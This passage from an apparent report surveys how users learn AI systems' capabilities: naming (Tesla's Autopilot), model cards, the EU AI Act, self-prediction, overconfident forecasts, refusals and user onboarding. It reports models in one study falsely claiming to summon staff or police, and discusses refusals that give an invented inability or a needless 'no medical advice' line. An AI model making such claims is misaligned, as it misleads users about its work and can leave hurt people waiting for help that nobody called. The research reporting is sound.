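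Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested such labels in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. They described a chatbot to 260 people with a metaphor that suggested either low competence, like a toddler, or high competence, like an experienced butler, and then had them work with it. Hidden human operators wrote the chatbot's replies without knowing which metaphor each participant had seen. People who had read a low-competence metaphor rated the chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again than those who had read a high-competence one. But in a separate study of people who had not yet used the system, metaphors of high competence and warmth attracted more interest.

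A modest label may therefore please users more than a grand one, at least when the system performs as well as the human operators did. A bad system might disappoint people under any label. But a label that pleases users can still misinform them. People who expected a toddler's abilities and got a competent human's were badly misinformed, and in real life they might never have asked for the harder tasks.

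In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how framing affects people's views of current LLMs. They assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. Participants then rated how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

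Watching the companion video led people to attribute these mental capacities to LLMs more strongly than watching the other videos or none. The machine and tool videos affected things such as trust and general feelings about LLMs, but not beliefs about their mental capacities. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later produced the same pattern. Participants in the follow-up also used LLM answers to look up facts, and those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

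The first study measured whether people believe an LLM can remember, but it did not measure practical expectations, such as whether a particular chatbot will recall last week's conversation. The follow-up result matters more here because it concerns what people did. It suggests that a short explanation of how a system works can make people more careful, even if it lists none of the system's limits.

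### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

In cars, a misleading name can be dangerous. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, published a survey that asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving the systems' names but not their makers. 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems. Those included General Motors' "Super Cruise", the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving.

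The survey measured what drivers in general infer from the name alone, while a Tesla owner also sees warnings and instructions. Those inferences still matter because passengers, buyers and people who borrow the car may know little more than the name.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips that required no action from the person in the driver's seat. The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla made those claims or when the DMV ruled.

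An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" before a sales suspension would begin. The DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had dropped the term from its California marketing and avoided the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla has sued to overturn the decision, arguing that it unfairly portrays the company as a fraud.

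Tesla has changed the system's name further in Europe. When Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version in April 2026, they stated that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving". By October, Tesla's European websites called it "Tesla Assisted Driving", while the US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Unlike the European name, the American one contradicts itself, so a driver has to give more weight to "Supervised" than to "Full Self-Driving".

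### Model cards and system cards

The fullest descriptions of AI systems are in documents that most users never open. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document of this kind, a model card of a page or two that accompanies a trained model. It describes what the model is for, who should use it and which uses are out of scope. It also reports test results, broken down by conditions that could affect performance, such as the demographic group of the people in a photograph. The section on out-of-scope uses comes close to describing the limits of what the model can do, though it may also include uses that the developer merely advises against.

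AI companies now publish much longer system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 was about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about 120. These cards don't reach casual users, partly because of their length and partly because they are separate documents on a company's website. Someone who opens an app to rewrite a cover letter has no reason to look for one.

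Even a patient reader would find few answers to everyday questions in a system card. Much of it covers dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether the model behaves as its developer intended. Those pages matter to researchers, governments and companies that build on the model. But a shopkeeper can't tell from a high score on a programming benchmark whether the assistant can fix her website. The product she uses may also lack a tool that the model had in the tests.

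Journalists and independent testers read these cards and pass on what they find, so the contents can reach the public indirectly. But news stories tend to feature a model's most alarming or impressive test results, so the public is less likely to learn which file types it can open.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosures compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also cover known risks, including those from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Where appropriate,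 they must describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

The provider owes this information to the deployer, which the Act defines as a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system therefore receives the instructions, but a loan applicant does not. The bank's staff should also benefit, because Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations.

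These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring or lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

A general chat assistant usually falls outside Article 13. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products with them, but not to the public. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but they don't have to say what the system can do, such as whether a chatbot can build a TODO app.

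### Makers who overstate and users who don't read

Disclosure may well not work in practice, because makers profit from overstating what their products can do and because users skip what makers tell them.

Tesla's conduct fits the concern about profit. Claims Journal reports that the company typically charges $99 a month for Full Self-Driving and calls the system an important source of income for Tesla's car business. Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" in California under threat of a suspended licence, and changed the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe while seeking approval there. In the experiment on metaphors, people were keener to try a system that sounded competent, which suggests why a company might choose such names.

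The same experiment suggests that exaggeration can drive users away, because people who expected a highly competent chatbot were less willing to keep using it. That matters to a company that depends on subscriptions. But this risk restrains makers only when users notice the shortfall and can leave without much harm, as when a customer cancels a disappointing writing assistant. It is less of a safeguard with cars, because a driver may discover the system's limits in a crash.

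Lawsuits are an uncertain substitute for regulators. In October 2026, a US appeals court broke up a class action by buyers who said Tesla had misled them into believing that its cars could fully drive themselves. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because there was no proof that every member of the class had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling concerned whether the buyers could sue as a group. It shows how hard it can be for buyers to sue together over a claim on a website, because they first have to show that they all saw it.

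Honest disclosures on a website also have trouble reaching people, and the experiments mostly avoid this problem by making sure participants pay attention. Chen and colleagues kept participants on each screen until that part of the video had finished. In the writing experiment, the submit button stayed disabled until a suggestion appeared. Li and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check, yet 22 of the 60 people who remained in their Guideline 2 experiment could not tell the two products apart. The only difference was that one product offered designs "you might like" and the other offered designs "you will like".

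The effects of these disclosures are therefore likely to be weaker outside the laboratory, where people can close the video or ignore the text. This is a reason to put disclosures where people will see them while doing something else. A user who wants to search the web will look for the switch that turns it on, and one who pastes a link is likely to see a notice beside it. People learn a product's name without effort, so a misleading name gives them a false impression that a careful paragraph in the manual may never correct.

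## When the system is asked about its own abilities

People who don't read a product's documentation can still ask the assistant what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues found users in the WildChat logs asking the chatbot whether it could run code or make pictures. An LLM assistant may not answer such questions well, because the answer often depends on facts that are in neither its training data nor the conversation.

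### Why the answer may be wrong

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant, "Can you put this TODO app on my phone?" The answer depends on which tools the deployer (the company or person who builds the model into a product) has connected, and the model can't know that from its training.

The training data can also mislead. Developers collect most of the text before the model exists, so what it contains about AI assistants describes other systems. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves apply to them in particular. They put 12 models and model settings through nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They also asked each model to predict its results, then measured the correlation between predictions and results (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one).

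When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between what they wrote about themselves and how they behaved was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour slightly better than its own description did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and little knowledge of their own peculiarities. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better at predicting their own behaviour than much smaller models.

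One of the nine tests measured ability across different subjects. Predictions from a description had a correlation of 0.06 with the model's results, while the average results of the other models had a correlation of 0.83. A user who wants to know which subjects an assistant is weak in would learn more from other models' scores than from asking it. This is partly because models tend to struggle with the same subjects, so few weaknesses are specific to one model. But that shared pattern should also have been the easiest thing to predict from a description.

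Developers also train models on people's preferences between replies, and people may well prefer "Yes, I can do that" to a list of caveats. Eunna Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, cites research showing that this training makes models more inclined to go along with what users believe. Blandfort and Pawar found that models also judged themselves favourably, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

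General self-ratings are even less informative. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate themselves on pairs of opposite traits drawn from AI companies' published principles and policies, including OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Nearly all the models, from GPT-5.2 to the small open model OLMo-2 7B, rated themselves as knowledgeable. A rating that hardly varies between such different systems can't help anyone choose between them. It also doesn't test whether a model follows its developer's rules, since a model could learn to describe itself in the developer's terms without behaving accordingly. Narrower questions may not help much either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that when models were given a task description and rated their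 own skill at the task, their ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of success.

### Claims to have called for help

A wrong answer about a TODO app wastes some time, but Lee studied models dealing with people who had been hurt or were caught in a dispute. The models often claimed to be taking action they had no means of taking, which Lee calls Protective Capacity Hallucination. One model, in the role of a flight attendant's assistant, told a passenger with a burn, "I'm going to gently fan your arm with my hand."

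Lee gave each model a role in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes. The prompt made the model a water park's assistant, for example, but gave it no tools and did not describe the limits of the role. The model then received a scene from that setting. In the bar scene, one customer had hit another with a bottle, and in the library scene, two people were arguing over a book. Most scenes had two versions, one told by a single person and one in which the people involved spoke in turn. Between 30 June and 10 July 2026, Lee ran each of the 17 scene versions 100 times on each of eight models, for a total of 13,600 sessions.

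Human coders decided whether each reply contained a false claim of this kind. They counted "I'll call the police" and offers such as "Do you want me to call the staff?", since the model had no way to call anyone. They did not count "Tell a staff member", because it left the action to the user.

The table gives the average percentage of replies with such a claim. The service scenes are the two in the water park and those in the bar, restaurant, park and library.

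| Model | Service scenes, one speaker | Service scenes, several speakers | Conflict between partners, several speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 97 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18 | 100 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 18 | 77 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 93 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 48 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48 | 98 | 29 |
| Mistral Large | 4 | 81 | 6 |

When one person described violence by a partner, none of the eight models made a false claim in any session. When both partners spoke, the rate of false claims stayed low for most models, but it reached 40% in one scene each for Gemini and Gemma, so Lee's description of "floor levels in all eight models" is too strong.

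Most service chatbots talk to one person at a time, so the first column is closest to current use. Results in one scenario were worse than that column's averages. When a single visitor described a fight over a poolside spot that had left them with minor injuries, Claude claimed an ability it lacked in 57% of sessions, GPT-5.6 in 95%, and Gemini and Grok in all of them.

Lee argues that the model infers its abilities from its role. A real water park assistant could summon staff, so the model writes as if it could too. Lee also argues that training encourages models to be helpful everywhere, but that its lessons on what to do when they can't act cover only a few sensitive areas, such as domestic violence. In the scene with one speaker describing a partner's violence, the models referred the person to a crisis hotline in 76% to 100% of sessions, but they rarely did so in the service scenes where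 false claims were most common.

The hotline figures don't always fit this account. In the more severe scene with both partners speaking, five of the models almost never claimed to act, but they never mentioned a hotline either. They may have pointed people to other help, which Lee did not count. Some of the claims could also be deliberate role-play. For example, Grok narrated first aid in the flight scene as though it were in the cabin, which Lee treats as a separate phenomenon.

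The study is a preprint with a single named author, although its methods section mentions three. No real users took part. It used only one wording for each scene, and the versions with several speakers also specified a reply format, so the number of speakers may not be the only cause of the difference. Many real facility assistants can alert staff, so the model's guess was reasonable, but a wrong guess could still leave a person waiting for security that no one had alerted.

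Less dramatic claims can mislead in the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts a chatbot's promise to keep information private as a misrepresentation of its abilities, because nobody can plausibly expect it to keep that promise.

### What a deployer can put in the system prompt

The deployer can use the system prompt to supply the facts that the model lacks. For the coding assistant, the prompt could state that it can create files and run them in a test environment, but cannot install apps on a phone or publish them. It could also tell the model what to do when someone asks for these things, such as offering the files with installation instructions. To keep the model from claiming phone calls it never made or reminders it never set, the prompt could tell it not to report an action as done until a tool has confirmed it. If the deployer has barred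 certain topics, the prompt can tell the model to say they are off limits, so that users know to look elsewhere.

Lee recommends that deployers specify limits but did not test a prompt that did so, so we don't know how many of the false claims it would have prevented. The low rates in the partner scenes suggest that models can avoid such claims, but they don't show that a sentence in a system prompt is enough to prevent them.

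The prompt also has to match the product. If a deployer adds a web browser and leaves the old prompt in place, the assistant may turn down requests it could now handle. Deployers can reduce this risk by having software generate the prompt's list of tools from the product's settings.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that conversation alone can make an assistant's abilities clear. They suggest that the interface include icons for common features such as web search, or a standardised "specs sheet". They think it may matter more to signal which commonly assumed features are missing. An advantage of icons is that they don't depend on what the model writes.

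### Asking how likely it is to succeed

Before handing over a hard task, a user might ask the assistant how likely it is to succeed. If the assistant's forecasts are well calibrated, it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Even badly calibrated forecasts can be useful if they are higher for the tasks it will solve than for those it won't. Researchers measure this ranking ability as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

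Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

The errors were larger on harder work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. One copy of a model inspected the code and forecast whether another copy would complete the task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model listed 100 conjectures that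 it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and then tried to settle them. After the team removed problems that were badly stated or that someone had already solved, 87 remained.

| Study | Model | Average forecast | Actual success | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.53 |
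| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.64 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of the conjectures, but it settled nine. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but a mathematician who relied on the percentages would have wasted a lot of time. The model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly finished proof. The study design probably makes the model look more overconfident than it is in general, because the model picked problems by its own confidence, which tends to select the ones it most overrates.

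The ranking was more useful than the percentages. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. So it may make more sense to ask an assistant which of several jobs it is most likely to fail than to ask for its chance of success on one. With so few successes, though, the ranking score is imprecise, and Gemini 3 Pro's was close to what guessing would produce.

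A second opinion from another assistant may not help. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Asking for an estimate after the work was done didn't help much either. On one task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because of uncertainty about a technical name the solution needed. Its estimate rose to 82% after it reviewed a tidy-looking solution, but the solution failed. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence, although for GPT-5.2-Codex this lowered all the estimates without separating good work from bad.

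It is not clear that newer models forecast better. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but found no such trend in the Llama or GPT families. Models that reason at length before answering did no better on longer tasks than models that don't. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) likewise found that newer models were not always better calibrated when giving their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra don't show whether it forecasts better than older models, because nobody gave those models the same conjectures.

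Question difficulty seems to explain more of a model's overconfidence than the model's age does. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models' estimates of their own ability with their accuracy, and all 12 overestimated themselves more on hard questions than on standard ones. The GPT model's estimate was almost exactly right on the standard set and 43 percentage points too high on the hard one. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are overconfident mainly on difficult tasks. A model that usually predicts success will look well calibrated on tasks it usually gets right, which are the tasks where users least need a prediction.

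Some models choose tasks better when they are shown their earlier results. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each of which earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, even though it hardly improved at distinguishing tasks it could do from those it couldn't, and still overestimated its chances of success. Telling an assistant about its earlier failures may therefore make it more cautious, but this doesn't work for every model.

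Developers can also train models to judge their own limits. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to decide, before answering a question, whether to try it or pass it to a stronger model. Prompting alone had not produced reliable decisions. Models trained to imitate correct decisions, without any reasoning, often lost much of their ability to solve the problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, avoided this. For one four-billion-parameter model, it raised the quality of decisions on mathematics questions from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable questions.

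The gains on science questions were generally smaller. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the method works as well for the models behind popular assistants. Yang and colleagues also counted a mathematics question as solvable if the model got it right at least once in five attempts, but a user who gets only one answer would want a stricter standard.

### What a refusal means

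A refusal can also inform users about a system's limits, if they can tell what kind of limit caused it. "I can't help with that" may mean that the assistant lacks a tool or skill the task requires, that the deployer or developer has a rule against the task, or that the assistant judges this particular request to be harmful.

The coding assistant could give all three kinds of refusal. It cannot install the TODO app on a phone, its deployer may have forbidden it to discuss a rival company's tools, and it will not add a hidden feature that reports a spouse's location. In the first case the user needs a different tool, and in the second a different product might help. In the third, a user whose request the assistant has misjudged can explain what they meant. If the assistant says "I can't" in all three cases, the user may give up when a short explanation would have changed the answer, or keep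 rewording a request that the assistant is unable to carry out.

An AI system can also falsely say it "cannot" do something as a convenient excuse for refusing. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examines AI agents that tell people whether they are owed a remedy. Its grading rules count an invented technical limitation as a false claim, even if the agent was right to deny the remedy. This is a sensible standard for refusals in general, because a system can be right to refuse and still give a false reason.

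Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied how refusals affect people who use LLMs for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One man was telling a chatbot that alcohol tired him more as he got older when it replied, "I'm not able to give medical advice," though he hadn't asked for any. The refusal seems to have come from a rule the system misapplied, although it looked like a statement about ability. He felt that the chatbot was no longer on his side, and would have preferred it to check whether it had understood him.

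Participants distinguished hard refusals, which state plainly that the system won't continue, from soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. Hard refusals could feel shaming. Soft refusals may be gentler, but they can hide that there is a limit. One woman had come to prefer hard refusals because "they're easy to identify", whereas soft ones made it difficult to tell what was going on.

Users also wanted wording that blamed the system's limits and not them. One praised the companion app Replika for replying, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This is kinder than an accusation, but if the real reason is a company rule, the reply misrepresents a prohibition as an inability and suggests that the app will soon be able to help. Another participant suggested a reply that is both considerate and true, in which the assistant explains that it makes mistakes and doesn't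 want the user to be hurt by them.

### Warning people before a refusal

Both groups in Tang and colleagues' study wanted the system to explain its limits before anyone came to rely on it. One user proposed a short, mandatory introduction that began "let me explain what I can and can't do". A therapist compared this to her duty to warn patients that she must act if they seem likely to kill themselves, which they know before they decide what to tell her. Another professional wanted something like a medicine label, listing signs that the chatbot was no longer helping.

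An early warning would also make later refusals easier to interpret. Users who know from the start that a chatbot stops certain conversations and gives out a hotline number have less reason to take it personally. California now requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, so their operators know of at least one such interruption in advance and could tell users about it.

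These are wishes, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether a warning would reduce distress or whether people would remember it when they were upset. The study had few participants, all of them volunteers living in the United States. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. The refusal scenarios shown to participants came mainly from news stories and Reddit posts, which over-represent bad experiences. Even so, users' average rating of the refusals' psychological effects was 3.64 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, close to the midpoint. Some users later agreed with a refusal. One man had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but afterwards wished he had listened sooner.

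## Telling users how often and where the system fails

An assistant's predictions of its own success are usually too optimistic, so users need to learn about its failures from someone who has measured them. Guideline 2 in Microsoft's list is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", which Microsoft explains as helping users understand how often the system may make mistakes. Taken literally, this means giving users a percentage, but they can't tell from a percentage which answers to doubt.

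### What an average leaves out

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company decides whether claims are valid, with advice from an AI system. The AI judges 95% of type A claims correctly, and these make up 80% of all claims. It judges only half of type B claims, the other 20%, correctly. Working alone, the clerk is right 80% of the time on either type. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much her accuracy depends on when she takes the AI's advice.

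| What the clerk does | Right on type A (share of all claims) | Right on type B (share of all claims) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 76% | 10% | 86% |
| Always decides alone | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Accepts on A, decides alone on B | 76% | 16% | 92% |
| Accepts on B, decides alone on A | 64% | 10% | 74% |

If the company tells her only that the system is 86% accurate, she should accept all of its answers, because she is only 80% accurate on her own. To gain the other six points, she has to know that the system does badly on type B. If she thinks it does well on type B and badly elsewhere, she does worse than she would without the system.

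Partial knowledge of where the AI fails still helps her, but less than full knowledge. If she recognises only half of the type B claims and accepts the AI's answer on the rest, she is right 89% of the time. She is also right 89% of the time if she recognises every type B claim but needlessly distrusts the AI on a quarter of type A claims.

The example assumes that the clerk is better than the AI at type B. If she also got only half of those claims right, knowing where the AI fails would not help her. The example also assumes that she either takes the advice or ignores it, but real advice can influence people's judgement without fully determining it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients. When the AI's predictions were most correct, the nurses did 53% to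 67% better than without AI, but the predictions sometimes made their ratings worse.

### What a stated accuracy changes

Telling people a system's overall accuracy affects what they expect. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) studied an email assistant that highlights sentences asking for a meeting and offers to put the meeting in the user's calendar. People in a pretest expected it to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that it would disappoint most users, and tried three ways of preparing people for this: a gauge showing the 50% figure, a set of example sentences with the assistant's decision on each, and a slider for choosing between more missed requests and more false alarms.

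In the first study, which had 116 participants after exclusions, people who saw the gauge expected an accuracy about 11 percentage points lower than people who didn't. They still expected more than the 50% it showed, so they seem to have only partly believed it.

In the second study, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. Both versions of the assistant were 50% accurate, but one raised eight false alarms and missed two meeting requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests. People judged the version with more false alarms to be 13 points more accurate, and they were more willing to use it. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that users can easily ignore a wrong highlight, whereas a missed request means reading the email closely and entering the meeting by hand.

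Preparing people made them more accepting only of the version that missed requests, raising their average acceptance from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how accurately or quickly they handled the emails. Of the three techniques, the slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, even though it apparently did not improve the assistant, since the researchers had assigned each person a version at random. A design can make people more content with an imperfect system without helping them use it better.

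### Which boundaries people can learn

To do better than accepting everything the system produces, the clerk needs to know its error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested what makes an error boundary easy to learn.

In one experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so the workers could not learn to do the task themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always found the right answer but paid nothing. To earn much, they had to work out when Marvin failed.

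Even a simple pattern of errors took a while to learn. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost more money on small blue ones. Later the worker had learned to override Marvin on the blue ones but made a mistake on a red one. Most of the mistakes came in the first 45 rounds or so, before the worker realised that colour was irrelevant.

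Bansal and colleagues found that workers earned more when the boundary was simple, with Marvin failing on one combination of features, such as red squares, rather than two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. But when Marvin failed on only one combination, adding a condition to it raised scores, which the researchers attributed to the errors becoming more specific.

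Workers also learned where Marvin failed more easily when its errors were consistent. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the error region and never outside it, more and more workers chose the best action as the game went on. When it also failed on 15% of the objects outside that region, the share choosing the best action stayed close to half.

Each version of the game had only 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as probable spam. Some of the discarded workers may have been trying to learn the boundary and failing. If so, the results make learning it look easier than it is.

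An LLM's failures may look random to users even when they are not. GPT-5 was fairly consistent on most tasks near its time horizon, but users had no obvious way to tell which ones it would fail. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch, where the model represents two cases differently but a person can't tell them apart. Even a regular pattern of failures is hard to learn if it depends on features users can't see.

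The researchers conclude that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. The clerk's case supports this conclusion. A system that was right about 86% of both types would have the same average accuracy as hers, but she could never do better than 86% with it, because there would be no weaker type for her to handle herself. There is still little evidence on real systems. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

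### Teaching the boundary

Marvin's users learned each lesson from a mistake. Onboarding, meaning instruction or practice early in a person's use of a system, could teach users where the system works and where it fails with fewer mistakes. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier onboarding study in which participants saw examples of an AI's strengths and weaknesses and had to describe the pattern themselves. Only half described it correctly, and those who did performed better. The 2023 method therefore writes the descriptions for users.

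The method begins by collecting examples with known answers, the answers people give when they work alone, and a record of when they choose to use the AI's answer. The record shows where people already distrust the AI and so don't need to be taught to.

An algorithm then looks for groups of similar examples on which people should change their habits. It represents each example as a list of numbers, arranged so that examples with similar content have similar numbers, and searches for regions where one piece of advice, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would help most. The gain from a region is

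gain = Σ (*loss under people's current habits* − *loss if they follow the advice*)

where the sum runs over the examples in the region and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The region must not be too small or too large, and the same advice has to suit most of the examples in it.

Next, a language model describes the region in words, starting from 15 examples inside the region and five outside. The algorithm then finds an outside example that fits the description too well and an inside example that fits it badly, and the model writes a new description with both added to its examples. In one case, the first description was of highways at night in various kinds of weather. After the algorithm added a busy city street that resembled this description, the model revised it and eventually specified a clear, uncongested highway. The captions had mentioned cars only when they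 were present, so the model needed the contrast to detect their absence.

The lessons come last. A learner tries an example from the region with the AI's answer visible, and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the region's description, the advice, and how accurate people and the AI are there, and can browse more examples. At the end, they repeat any lesson they got wrong.

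Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. During the test, some participants also saw recommendations on whether to use the AI's answer for the current item.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
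| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points and cut the time per photograph from 7.8 seconds to 5.9. For exam questions, they made no difference to accuracy. GPT-3.5 was far better than the participants at these, so there was less to gain from overruling it, and its explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer. The researchers think people already knew from these statements when to be careful.

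Recommendations did not significantly help in either task. On the exam questions, people who got recommendations but no lessons scored five points lower than people who got neither, and took six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Being told what to do on each item seems to be a poor substitute for understanding the pattern.

Before the traffic-light test, even the people who got no lessons read a card, much like a model card, with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy in several categories. The people without lessons still did no better than people working alone. The card may have been hard to use. It listed accuracy of 90% for photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four and 86% for those with none, but someone who can't tell whether a photograph contains a traffic light doesn't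 know which figure applies. Subgroup figures are useful only when users can recognise the subgroup before they know the answer.

The traffic-light result is encouraging, but the experiment needs repeating. Each group had 50 people, who judged 20 photographs per condition. Another group received simpler lessons, which gave practice and feedback on regions found by an older algorithm but no descriptions. This group scored 80.4%, not significantly better than with no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that their regions made the difference. But scores for the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, about what chance could produce with groups of this size.

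The method also suits narrow, repeated work much better than open-ended use. A hospital that reads thousands of similar scans could collect the examples it needs. The provider of a general assistant would have to collect examples for contracts, recipes, spreadsheets and everything else people bring to it, and many of those tasks have no agreed right answer.

### Warnings beside particular answers

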